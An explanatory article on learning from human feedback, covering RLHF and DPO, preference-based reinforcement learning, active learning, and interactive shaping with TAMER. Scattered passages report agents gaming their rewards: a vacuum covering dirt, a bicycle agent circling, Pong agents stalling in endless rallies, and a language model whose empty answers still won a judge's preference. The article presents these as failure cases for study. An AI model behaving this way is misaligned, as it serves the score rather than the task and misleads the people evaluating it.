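# Interactive and human-in-the-loop machine learning before preference fine-tuning

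## Learning from people before and after preference fine-tuning

In human-in-the-loop machine learning, people repeatedly supply labels, feedback or corrections while a system trains or runs. Researchers have worked on it for decades, in programs that sort documents, robots that learn from praise and websites that recommend films. Since 2022, most people have encountered it through preference fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a pretrained language model to produce answers that people, or models used in their place, prefer. ChatGPT and Claude were both trained this way. Preference fine-tuning shares much of its mathematics and many of its difficulties with the older work.

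### Supervised learning and reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, a program receives examples with the right answers and adjusts itself until it can answer correctly for examples it has not seen. For a spam filter, people mark ten thousand emails as spam or not spam, and the filter learns to mark new ones.

Reinforcement learning does without the right answers. The learner, which the field calls an agent, acts by trial and error and gets only an occasional signal of how well it is doing. Its basic terms are easiest to see in chess:

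- The *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as the position on the board.
- An *action* is something the agent can do there, such as moving a bishop.
- The *reward* is a number that follows an action, such as 1 for a move that wins the game and 0 for any other.
- A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, such as "in this position, move the bishop". For a language model, the policy is the model itself.
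- The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three moves from now is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 today. At γ = 0 it is worth nothing, and the agent is myopic.

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the word "reward" to the psychology of animal learning and the mathematics to the control theory of the 1950s.

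Rewards are often hard to specify by hand. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) point to a simulated cancer treatment whose designers gave the death of the patient a reward of −60. Choosing −60 rather than −50 or −600 is arbitrary, yet the treatment policy may depend on it. Rewards also have loopholes. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) describe a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera no longer detects dirt, so it may cover the dirt up. A person watching the robot could easily say which of two cleaning runs was better, even though they could not easily write a better reward function.

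### Five traditions of learning from people

Active learning developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Labels cost money, so the learner chooses which examples a person should label. Much of the theory assumes an oracle, an idealized labeller who answers every question correctly and without tiring.

In interactive machine learning, a person sees the model's output, corrects it, and sees the updated result within seconds or minutes. The name dates from the early 2000s. Machine teaching, a closely related field, is the study of how a teacher who knows a concept should choose examples, features and explanations for a learner.

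Mixed-initiative systems let either the person or the machine take the next step, ask a question or hand over control. The idea goes back to computer tutors of around 1970, and designers of office software took it up in the 1990s.

Recommender systems began in the early 1990s as a way to filter messages and news by other readers' ratings. They came to depend on implicit feedback, which is behaviour such as clicks or watch time that is used as evidence of what a person wants.

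In interactive shaping, a person watches an agent and gives it positive or negative signals as it acts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists work from 2001 among the early examples, followed by TAMER in 2009 and COACH in 2017.

### Preference fine-tuning step by step

A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is different from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described what became the standard remedy, a three-step process that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

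In the first step, a team of 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had picked with a screening test, wrote good answers to prompts as demonstrations. GPT-3 then learned to imitate these answers by ordinary supervised learning. The dataset for this step had about 13,000 prompts.

In the second step the model produces several answers to the same prompt and contractors rank them, which yields pairwise comparisons. The comparisons, on about 33,000 prompts, train a reward model: a model that gives any answer a single number, predicting how highly a person would rate it. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

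P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

An example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the formula. A student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. Answer A suggests a polite apology, an explanation and a new date. Answer B suggests saying that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0. The formula then gives A a probability of being preferred of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73.

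Suppose a labeller chooses A. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeller's choice, here −ln 0.73 = 0.31. Training makes a mild correction, pushing r_A up and r_B down with a strength of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the labeller had chosen B, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have pushed r_A down and r_B up with a strength of 0.73.

Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. The reward therefore has no natural zero, like Elo ratings in chess. The formula also assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale. If half the labellers firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B, the best fit is r_A = r_B, the same as if nobody could tell the two answers apart.

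The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model towards higher scores. In the simplest reading, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action that receives one reward, so there is no later reward to discount.

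Developers do not let the model chase the score freely. They subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model:

adjusted reward = r − β × ln(probability of the answer under the new model / probability under the starting model)

If β = 0.1 and training has made answer A 150 times as likely as it was, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 150, or about 0.5, so A's score of 2.0 counts as 1.5. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

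The procedure worked well for InstructGPT. Labellers preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred it at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and made no claim about human values in general.

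Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines the second and third steps into one. Under the penalized objective, the reward for an answer equals β × ln(the best policy's probability for the answer / the starting model's probability) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That second term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference of two rewards. DPO therefore substitutes the first term for r_A and r_B and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. In tests on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed at least as well as the PPO route.

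### Preference-based reinforcement learning before 2017

Learning a policy from comparisons is older than its use on language models. Kaufmann and colleagues date it to 2011, when two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning.

Fürnkranz and colleagues started from the observation that chess players had been recording preferences for years. Annotators mark good moves with "!" and blunders with "??", and they label positions as equal, slightly better for White and so on. These labels show that a decisive advantage is better than a slight one, but not by how much. The group's algorithm plays out each available action from a given state, compares the outcomes, and learns to rank the actions without assigning them numerical values. Later work on annotated chess games, which Wirth and colleagues review, came close to the strength of a hand-built evaluation function.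 It needed 2.12 million preferences for its best results, as well as 15 features that people had defined beforehand.

The other group was interested in swarm robots. Because the goal is defined for the whole swarm, an expert can't write a reward for a single robot or show it what to do, but can still recognize better behaviour. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) described a loop for this case. The robot demonstrates a behaviour, the expert says whether it beats the best one so far, and the program updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and searches for a new policy to show. To keep the number of questions small, the program summarizes each behaviour by the share of time spent in various combinations of sensor and motor readings, and models the expert's preferences as a weighted sum of those shares.

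They tested APRIL on two small simulated problems, driving a car up a hill and dosing a cancer drug. After about 15 comparisons, APRIL performed as well as a rival method that started from a full expert demonstration. But the expert in these runs was a program that made no mistakes. In the cancer problem, it always chose the treatment that ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity.

In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* replaced whole demonstrations with comparisons of short clips. The expert saw two clips that began in the same state and said which was closer to the desired behaviour. Most clips lasted ten time steps, but those for riding a bicycle lasted 300, or a few seconds. The expert was again a program, and its occasional errors followed the same noise model that the learner assumed.

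Wirth and colleagues found this pattern across most of the field. Typical methods needed 5 to 40 preferences on toy problems, and researchers usually derived those preferences from a known numerical reward. Few methods could represent a taste more complicated than a weighted sum of features. Exceptions included a real robot arm that learned to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running. But by 2017 there was still little evidence that the method would work with ordinary people or on large problems.

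### What was new in 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) supplied a good part of that evidence in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They credited the basic approach to Akrour's group and the use of short clips to Wilson's, and scaled the approach up by using deep neural networks for both the reward model and the policy. On Atari games, these networks worked from the screen, with no hand-designed features. The Bradley-Terry formula compared total predicted reward over clips of one or two seconds, assuming that a person answered at random 10% of the time. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then took three to five seconds per comparison.

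On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons, were uneven. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human judgments beat the one trained on the true score, apparently because labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent trained on human judgments never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Each result with real people comes from a single run, so the differences between games are somewhat uncertain.

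In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour. The task had no true reward against which to measure the robot's performance.

The low cost of human feedback mattered as much as the backflip. Christiano and colleagues collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, but used less than ten times as much human time because their clips were so short. They estimated that an Atari game required about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and about $25 of computing. They also let the system choose which clips people compared, with mixed results.

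The move to language took a few more years. Lambert and colleagues describe work in 2019 that had people choose among four continuations of a text, work in 2020 that used pairwise comparisons of summaries, and then general question answering with InstructGPT. They also point out that control problems and games have a clear notion of success that language tasks lack. Christiano's group could check a learned reward against the real score in a game, but there is no such score for a task like writing a reply to a professor.

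### Practice in 2026

In an October 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues still teach the pipeline of demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning, alongside DPO. But people no longer fill every role in it. A large, already well-aligned model sometimes writes the demonstrations, and specialized "judge" models often compare answers when developers evaluate the result. A language model can also supply the training comparisons by applying a rubric that people wrote to thousands of pairs of answers.

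Developers also use rewards computed by a program, which can run generated code against tests or compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. Nobody has to judge individual answers, though somebody still has to write the tests. Human comparisons have become one signal among several, and they are hardest to replace for qualities that a program can't check this way, such as tact or tone.

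### Carried over, rediscovered, dropped or superseded

A lesson from the earlier traditions can have met one of four fates, and each needs its own evidence.

A lesson is *carried over* if current practice keeps it and a citation, a shared author, or an acknowledged borrowing links that practice to the earlier work. Learning a reward from comparisons qualifies, since Christiano's group credits Akrour's and the InstructGPT team credits Christiano's. Resemblance alone is not enough, because two groups that use the Bradley-Terry formula, for example, could each have taken it from the statistics literature without knowing of the other.

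A lesson is *rediscovered* if later researchers found it again independently. The evidence is an earlier result, a later one that its authors present as their own, and no sign that they knew of the earlier one. Researchers sometimes read work they don't cite, so this verdict is usually less certain than the first.

A lesson is *dropped* if current practice does not apply it even though the problem it addressed remains. Showing this requires both descriptions of current training that do not include the remedy and a recent measurement showing that the problem persists. Without the measurement, the remedy might be absent because it is no longer needed.

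A lesson is *superseded* when a change in conditions has removed the need for it, and the evidence must show which condition changed and that the change removed the need. Hand-designed features are a fair example. Earlier researchers relied on compact descriptions of behaviour because a few dozen comparisons were not enough to learn from richer ones. Deep networks that learn from the screen removed the need for hand-designed features, but they required several thousand comparisons per game.

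## Choosing which examples people should label

Labelling every example usually takes too much time or money, so anyone building a system that learns from people has to choose which examples to ask about. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives the example of speech recognition, where marking the phonemes in a recording can take a trained linguist 400 times as long as the recording lasts, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech. Active learning tries to select the examples whose labels will improve the model most.

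### The query loop

In the most common version, the developer starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones, then repeats four steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled examples.
2. Score every example in the pool by how useful its label is likely to be.
3. Send the example with the highest score, or a batch of them, to a person.
4. Add the answers to the labelled set and train again.

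The methods differ mainly in how they compute the score. Uncertainty sampling favours the examples that the current model is least sure how to label. A common measure of this is entropy:

H(x) = −Σ P(y|x) log₂ P(y|x)

The sum runs over the possible labels y. With two labels, H is 1 when the model gives each a probability of one half, and 0 when the model is certain.

Query by committee trains several models on the same labels and looks for examples on which they disagree. Each of the C models votes for a label, V(y) is the number of votes for label y, and the score is the entropy of the votes:

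D(x) = −Σ (V(y)/C) log₂ (V(y)/C)

Suppose a spam filter averages the probabilities from three models to get its estimate. The pool contains three unlabeled emails.

| Email | Probability of spam from each model | Average | H | Votes (spam–not spam) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery prize | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 3–0 | 0 |
| Shop newsletter | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 3–0 | 0 |
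| Invoice from an unknown firm | 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 2–1 | 0.92 |

For the invoice, H = −(0.63 log₂ 0.63 + 0.37 log₂ 0.37) = 0.42 + 0.53 = 0.95, and D = −(⅔ log₂ ⅔ + ⅓ log₂ ⅓) = 0.39 + 0.53 = 0.92.

Uncertainty sampling picks the newsletter, and query by committee picks the invoice. The invoice is probably the better one to ask about, because any answer will show that at least one model was badly wrong. All three models give the newsletter close to even odds, perhaps because some people want newsletters and others don't, and one more person's opinion would not change that.

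Preference data contain many pairs of answers that are about equally good. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two equally good answers each have a probability of 0.5 of being preferred, which is where entropy is highest. A program that selects uncertain comparisons will therefore tend to send people the pairs they find hardest to tell apart.

### The best case

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 blood samples sorted by the concentration of a marker. Every sample below an unknown cut-off is healthy and every sample above it is diseased, but only a pathologist can tell them apart. The program selects the middle sample for the pathologist to label. If it is diseased, the cut-off lies in the lower half, so the program selects the middle of that half next, and so on. Each label halves the remaining possibilities, and since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten labels are enough to find the cut-off.

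Labelling in random order is much slower. To locate the cut-off exactly, the pathologist has to label the samples immediately on either side of it, which takes 667 labels on average. The gap widens as the number of samples grows. Dasgupta notes in *Two faces of active learning* that this kind of search requires about 20 labels where random labelling requires a million.

Such savings depend on a rule that fits the data perfectly and a labeller who makes no mistakes. If the pathologist gets the first sample wrong, the program asks its other nine questions about the wrong half. Dasgupta also gives limits for the more usual case, in which even the best available rule gets a fraction ν of examples wrong. To get within ε of that rule's error rate, ordinary learning needs on the order of dν/ε² labels when ε is small compared with ν, where d measures how flexible the family of rules is. For some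 data, no active learner can do better than about dν²/ε², so the best general guarantee is to reduce the number of labels to about a fraction ν of what ordinary learning needs. If the best rule is wrong 20% of the time, 10,000 labels might become 2,000, a useful saving but far smaller than going from a million to 20.

Results on real text were even more modest, though often good. Settles reports a test in which a program sorted 2,000 Usenet posts into baseball and hockey. After 30 labels, uncertainty sampling reached 81.0% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for random selection, and it stayed ahead throughout the first 100 labels.

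### Questions that people could not answer

Some early programs generated the examples to be labeled instead of picking them from a pool. This method suits a search for the boundary between classes, since the program can construct an input exactly where a label would help most. Baum and Lang tried it on simulated problems in which a hidden neural network supplied the labels and could classify any input, however strange. These problems were hard for ordinary training, which still got 10% of its training examples wrong on the larger ones after 150 hours of computing.

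In 1992 they tried the method with people, on handwritten digits. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that a typical question showed a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people answered so inconsistently that the attempt failed. Angluin and colleagues add that psychologists would have expected this, because people are generally inconsistent about where exactly a concept ends.

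Angluin and colleagues responded with a theory in which the labeller may say "I don't know". In one version, the finished classifier may classify those inputs either way, because nobody can say which answer is right. Most practitioners chose the simpler remedy of drawing questions from a pool of real examples. Composed questions still work well when the answers don't come from people. Settles describes a laboratory robot that designed its own experiments on yeast, which either grows or doesn't, however odd the mixture. These experiments cost a hundredth as much as experiments generated at random.

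### Examples that were never asked about

When examples are picked from a pool, the training set looks less and less like the data the model will be used on. The first few labeled examples are a random sample, but later ones cluster where the current model's predictions are uncertain.

Dasgupta illustrates the danger with four groups of examples along a line and a model that consists of a single cut-off, with everything to the left negative and everything to the right positive:

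- Group A holds 45% of the data, all negative.
- Group B holds 5%, all positive.
- Group C holds 5%, with a negative left half and a positive right half.
- Group D holds 45%, all positive.

The best cut-off lies between A and B. It misclassifies only the negative half of C, for an error of 2.5%. But ten random starting labels miss group B 60% of the time. If they come only from A and D, the first cut-off falls around C, and the program then selects only examples from C for labeling. It eventually splits C perfectly but misclassifies all of B, for an error of 5%. More labels will not help, because the model is confident about B and never selects examples from it.

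The same thing happens when programs search for relevant documents. Active learning concentrates on the boundary between relevant and irrelevant documents and can overlook whole clusters of relevant ones, which Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen call the missed cluster effect. They proposed limiting the search to a part of the collection that is rich in relevant documents.

Theorists found remedies with guarantees. One keeps track of every rule that still fits the labels and asks about any example on which two of those rules disagree. In Dasgupta's example, a cut-off to the left of B remains possible until someone labels something in B, so the learner can't ignore B. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford proposed another remedy, which gives each example some chance of selection and corrects for that chance afterwards. An example with a 1 in 20 chance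 of selection counts 20 times if selected.

### Data that suited only the model that chose them

Labels usually outlast the model they were collected for. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2019) had one type of model choose the training data for text classification and for finding names in text, then trained a different type of model on that data. The second model did not consistently do better than it did with a random sample of the same size. Even when the model stayed the same, the gains varied from task to task. Developers can't find out beforehand which selection method will work, because testing several would use up the labels the method was supposed to save.

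A recent experiment suggests the same is true of language models. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of the same 2-billion-parameter model on different demonstrations, then tuned each copy on three sets of preference data. The set that gave one copy its best win rate gave the other its worst. They concluded that the model in training should choose its own data. That is reasonable for a single training run, but a company that plans to reuse its comparisons for next year's model might not want the current model to choose them.

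*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) found that selection can also waste labels on questions a model cannot learn. In tests with five models and four datasets for answering questions about pictures, a wide variety of active learning methods failed to beat random selection. The methods kept choosing groups of unlearnable questions, such as those that required reading text in the picture or knowing facts from outside it. A model remains uncertain about such questions no matter how many of them people label, so the program keeps requesting more. The methods worked better once the researchers removed these questions from the pool.

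### Labellers who got tired of being asked

All these methods treat the person as an oracle. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, asked 24 people to teach simple concepts to a humanoid robot called Simon. The robot asked a question at every turn, only under certain conditions, only when the teacher invited one, or never. Asking questions helped it learn, but when it asked at every turn, teachers found the questions annoying and some lost track of what they had taught it.

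Asking questions only occasionally avoided most of these problems, whether the robot or the teacher chose when. Losing track of what the robot has learned is the more serious complaint, because a teacher who knows this can volunteer an example that the robot would never have asked about. Designers of office software had already worked on the separate problem of deciding when a question is worth the interruption.

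How a question is asked also affects the answer. Rosenthal and Dey (2010), in *Towards Maximizing the Accuracy of Human-Labeled Sensor Data*, varied the information shown with each request for a label. People were most accurate when they saw enough context and the system's guess, but not how uncertain the system was. A guess can also mislead people. Rosenthal and Dey could check the labels against what people had reported about their own activities and emails, but someone collecting preferences usually has nothing to check them against.

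### Selection and timing in 2017

Christiano and colleagues brought query by committee into deep reinforcement learning. Their system trained three reward models, collected ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, and sent people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. To handle ambiguous pairs, it let labellers say that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them, and it discarded the pairs they could not compare.

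Christiano and colleagues then tested whether choosing the pairs had helped by rerunning the system with pairs chosen at random. They used about as many labels as in the main experiments, with five runs of each robotics task and three of each Atari game. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement gave worse results than choosing at random. Human labelling mistakes can't explain this, because a program supplied every label in these tests from the true score. The researchers called their measure of uncertainty crude and thought a better one would estimate how useful each answer would be.

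The timing of the labels mattered more. In another version of the test, the system collected all its comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, because the agent soon reached situations that the early clips had not shown. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score, and played endless rallies of the same repeated shots. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

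They also doubted that reducing the number of labels further would save much money. Computing already cost enough that halving the number of questions would have cut the total bill for an Atari game by less than a third.

### Three recent studies that seem to disagree

Researchers have since tried selecting examples for language models, and their results look contradictory. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit. The experiments used online DPO, in which the model in training keeps writing new answers, a judge compares them and the model learns from the result. The selector first picked the prompts on which the model's answers had the highest entropy, then the pairs of answers to those prompts with the widest gap in implicit reward, the score that DPO derives from the model's own probabilities.

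With GPT-5 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on random pairs beat its starting version 54.7% of the time. Trained on selected pairs, it won 49.0% of the time, so by this measure the training did not improve it. Selection also made each round of questions and training take 181 seconds instead of 9.

Lin and colleagues report the opposite. Their method, ActiveDPO, earned higher average rewards than random selection across three models and two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering questions at length. It calculates how training on each pair would change the model's parameters and favours pairs whose effects differ most from those of the pairs already chosen.

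Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, report larger gains. They had 30 language models answer each prompt. An ensemble of small reward models estimated each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selector then chose two answers, and a large language model judged which was better. With the best selectors, training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better model than training on 60,000 random pairs.

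| | Oh and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the trained model (parameters) | 1.7 to 7 billion | 2 to 7 billion | 8 billion |
| Source of the answers | the model in training | the model in training | 30 models from 12 families |
| Preferred pairs | uncertain prompts, wide gap in implicit reward | pairs unlike those already chosen | one strong and one weak answer |
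| Labels | from sets of 10,000 examples | 50 per round | up to 60,000 in the main test |
| Labeller | reward models or GPT-5 models | a reward model | a large language model |
| Measure of success | win rate under the judge, plus seven benchmarks | average score from the reward model that labelled | four benchmarks, plus one for reward models |
| Compared with random selection | no consistent gain | higher average reward | much higher scores |

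### Why the results differ

The three studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Melikidze and colleagues also tested a selector that selects only for uncertainty. The model it trained gained an average of 0.016 on the four benchmarks, which run from 0 to 1, compared with 0.046 for random selection and 0.127 for the selector that paired an answer likely to be strong with one likely to be weak. So Melikidze and colleagues agree with Oh's group that seeking uncertainty doesn't help to tune a model, and their own gains come from selecting for something other than uncertainty.

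The newsletter problem explains much of this. When two answers are about equally good, the judge's choice between them is partly noise, and DPO trains the model to imitate that noise. The choice is less noisy when one answer is clearly better. Two other selection methods in the study, designed to find the best available answers, often paired two strong ones and also did worse than random selection.

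Oh's selector did favour wide gaps, but this didn't help, probably because of two differences. All its candidates came from one model, so there were fewer real differences in quality than among 30 models of many sizes. It also measured the gap with the implicit reward of the model being trained. Lin and colleagues tested the earlier method of this type that Oh's group built on, and it did well on one model but worse than random selection on another. Lin's group suggests that as training proceeds, a wide gap increasingly marks a pair that the model already ranks correctly and can learn little more from.

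ActiveDPO's gains are harder to interpret because the method chose only 50 pairs per round from 3,000, and selection is most likely to help when labels are that scarce. Lin and colleagues expect the differences between methods to shrink with larger models and noisier data.

Their measure of success is also weak because the same reward model supplied the labels and graded the results. Such grades can be misleading. In one run by Oh and colleagues, a small model gradually stopped answering. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the judge preferred the model to its starting version more than 70% of the time. Nothing suggests that this happened with ActiveDPO, but a higher average reward doesn't rule it out.

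The gains Melikidze and colleagues report are more convincing because they also appear on a test scored without a judge. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, the strong-and-weak selector raised accuracy from 75.8% to 81.3%, compared with 78.2% for random selection.

It is less clear how much of the gain required active learning. A fixed rule did slightly better on average, gaining 0.137 without labels or uncertainty estimates. The rule took one answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, and assumed the larger model's answer was better.

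However, the fixed rule was much less versatile. Its pairs were far worse than random ones as training data for a separate reward model, and its advantage shrank sharply under two alternatives to DPO. Random selection did well under those alternatives when there was plenty of data. The active selectors gave good results on all these tests, using one comparison per prompt.

Active selection may also help preserve a model's general abilities. In some of Oh's tests, random selection occasionally ruined these abilities and active selection did not. With one weak judge, a 2-billion-parameter model lost an average of 12 percentage points on standard benchmarks after random selection and 0.4 points after active selection. But there were only three runs of each, and with the same judge on another dataset, active selection damaged a model instead.

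### Dropped or superseded

Uncertainty sampling is best described as superseded when a model labels the preference data. It was designed for models that had learned almost nothing and for labels that were expensive to collect. A pretrained model has already learned a great deal, and a judge model can label thousands of pairs cheaply. Under those conditions, Oh and colleagues found that the extra computation brought no benefit, and Melikidze and colleagues found that selecting for uncertainty did harm. Developers of open models seem to manage without it. According to Melikidze and colleagues, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 used a fixed recipe for choosing pairs, and Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 paired a large model's answers with a small one's.

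The case is weaker when people do the labelling, especially experts. None of the three studies had people label pairs, and the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. If a doctor charges $20 to compare two answers, three minutes of extra computing adds little to the cost. The model may also know little enough about the subject for the old reasoning to apply, but that is an open question. A developer who tries a selection method should compare it with random selection and test the result with something other than the judge that supplied the labels.

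Choosing pairs carefully still helps, but the best criterion is now to pick pairs with a clear winner, which is nearly the opposite of the original criterion. The 2017 finding about timing has held up better. In Oh's study, even the random pairs came from the model at its current stage of training, which may be part of why they were hard to beat.

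## Training an agent with reward and punishment from a person

In interactive shaping, the trainer decides when to give feedback, often by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval, whereas in active learning the program decides when to ask a person for it. As with comparisons, the trainer only has to recognize good behaviour.

Several early researchers used a person's rewards and punishments as the reward signal in ordinary reinforcement learning. However, people give more praise than the algorithms allow for, so an agent that looks far enough ahead can get more reward by never finishing the task.

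### Two meanings of "shaping"

The word "shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals by rewarding closer and closer approximations of the behaviour he wanted. Interactive shaping keeps that meaning. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) points out that reinforcement learning researchers more often use the word for adding a bonus to the task's existing reward, usually because that reward comes too rarely to learn from.

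Rewarding an agent for progress can backfire. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a target and rewarded it for moving towards it. They set no matching penalty for riding away, so the agent learned to ride in circles near the start, collecting the reward on part of every lap.

A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the target. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra

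F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9, the bicycle starts two metres from the target, and it covers one metre per step. Riding straight there earns bonuses of 1.1 and 1.0, for a discounted total of 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 2.0. If the bicycle first rides a metre in the wrong direction, the bonuses are −0.7, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which also total 2.0 after discounting. The potentials along the way cancel out, so every route to the target earns the same total, and circling forever earns no more. The bonus therefore can't change which policy is best. It can still speed up learning, because a first step towards the target earns 1.1 and a first step away earns −0.7, even before the agent has ever reached the target.

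*Length Value Model* (2026), which discusses such a bonus for language models, lists two conditions for the guarantee: the bonus must use the same discount factor as the original reward, and the potential must stay fixed during training. The theorem also assumes that the original reward already describes the task. In interactive shaping, the trainer's signals are usually the only reward, so there is no original policy to preserve.

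### TAMER

The best-known method of interactive shaping is TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Knox and Stone (2008) introduced it for slow-moving tasks, and their 2009 version also handles fast ones.

The program first works out which actions a signal refers to. In the Mountain Car task, a simulated car rocks between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top of one. The agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. TAMER treats every moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before a signal as equally likely to be the one the signal refers to. If the trainer presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets none of the credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

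Next, the program fits a model that predicts the trainer's reward. In these experiments the prediction is w · f, a weighted sum of features that describe the state and the action. When a signal h arrives, the program averages the features of the recent actions according to their credit, giving f̄, and adjusts the weights:

w ← w + step size × (h − w · f̄) × f̄

Silence leaves the model unchanged, because a trainer who gives no signal may be satisfied or may have stopped watching.

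The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It doesn't need to try actions at random, because if the trainer keeps punishing one action, its predicted reward eventually falls below another's and the agent tries that one instead.

TAMER ignores all later reward, which amounts to a discount factor of 0, because the trainer's feedback should already account for the future. A chess teacher who approves of a sacrifice has considered what it leads to, so the approval is a judgment of the move itself. Learning from such judgments is ordinary supervised learning, which is much easier than working out which of many earlier moves led to a win.

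Knox and Stone had nine people train agents to play Tetris and reported each person's third run. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. An earlier learning program had cleared 5 lines at that stage and took about 120 games to reach 50. Other programs eventually played far better. The strongest reached 586,103 lines per game, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned nothing in the first 500.

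Agents with human trainers thus learned faster at first but peaked at a much lower level than agents that learned on their own. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could improve any further. The early advantage of human training was smaller in Mountain Car, where a well-tuned program that learned without a trainer caught up after about five attempts.

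### What people do with a reward signal

TAMER assumes that people use their signals to judge what the agent has just done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had already tested this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), using a video game in which 18 people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Trainers dragged the mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They could also click on an object to show that the message was about it, but the learning program ignored this and treated every message as an ordinary reward, with a discount factor of 0.75.

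Seventeen of the 18 taught the task successfully, but they didn't use reward in the way the program assumed. On average, 69.8% of a trainer's signals were positive. The researchers first thought this was because Sophie earned more praise as her cooking improved. But in the first quarter of training, most people were already giving more praise than punishment, well before Sophie was doing the right things.

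Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have treated Sophie as a pupil who needed encouragement, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have given up on punishment because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it.

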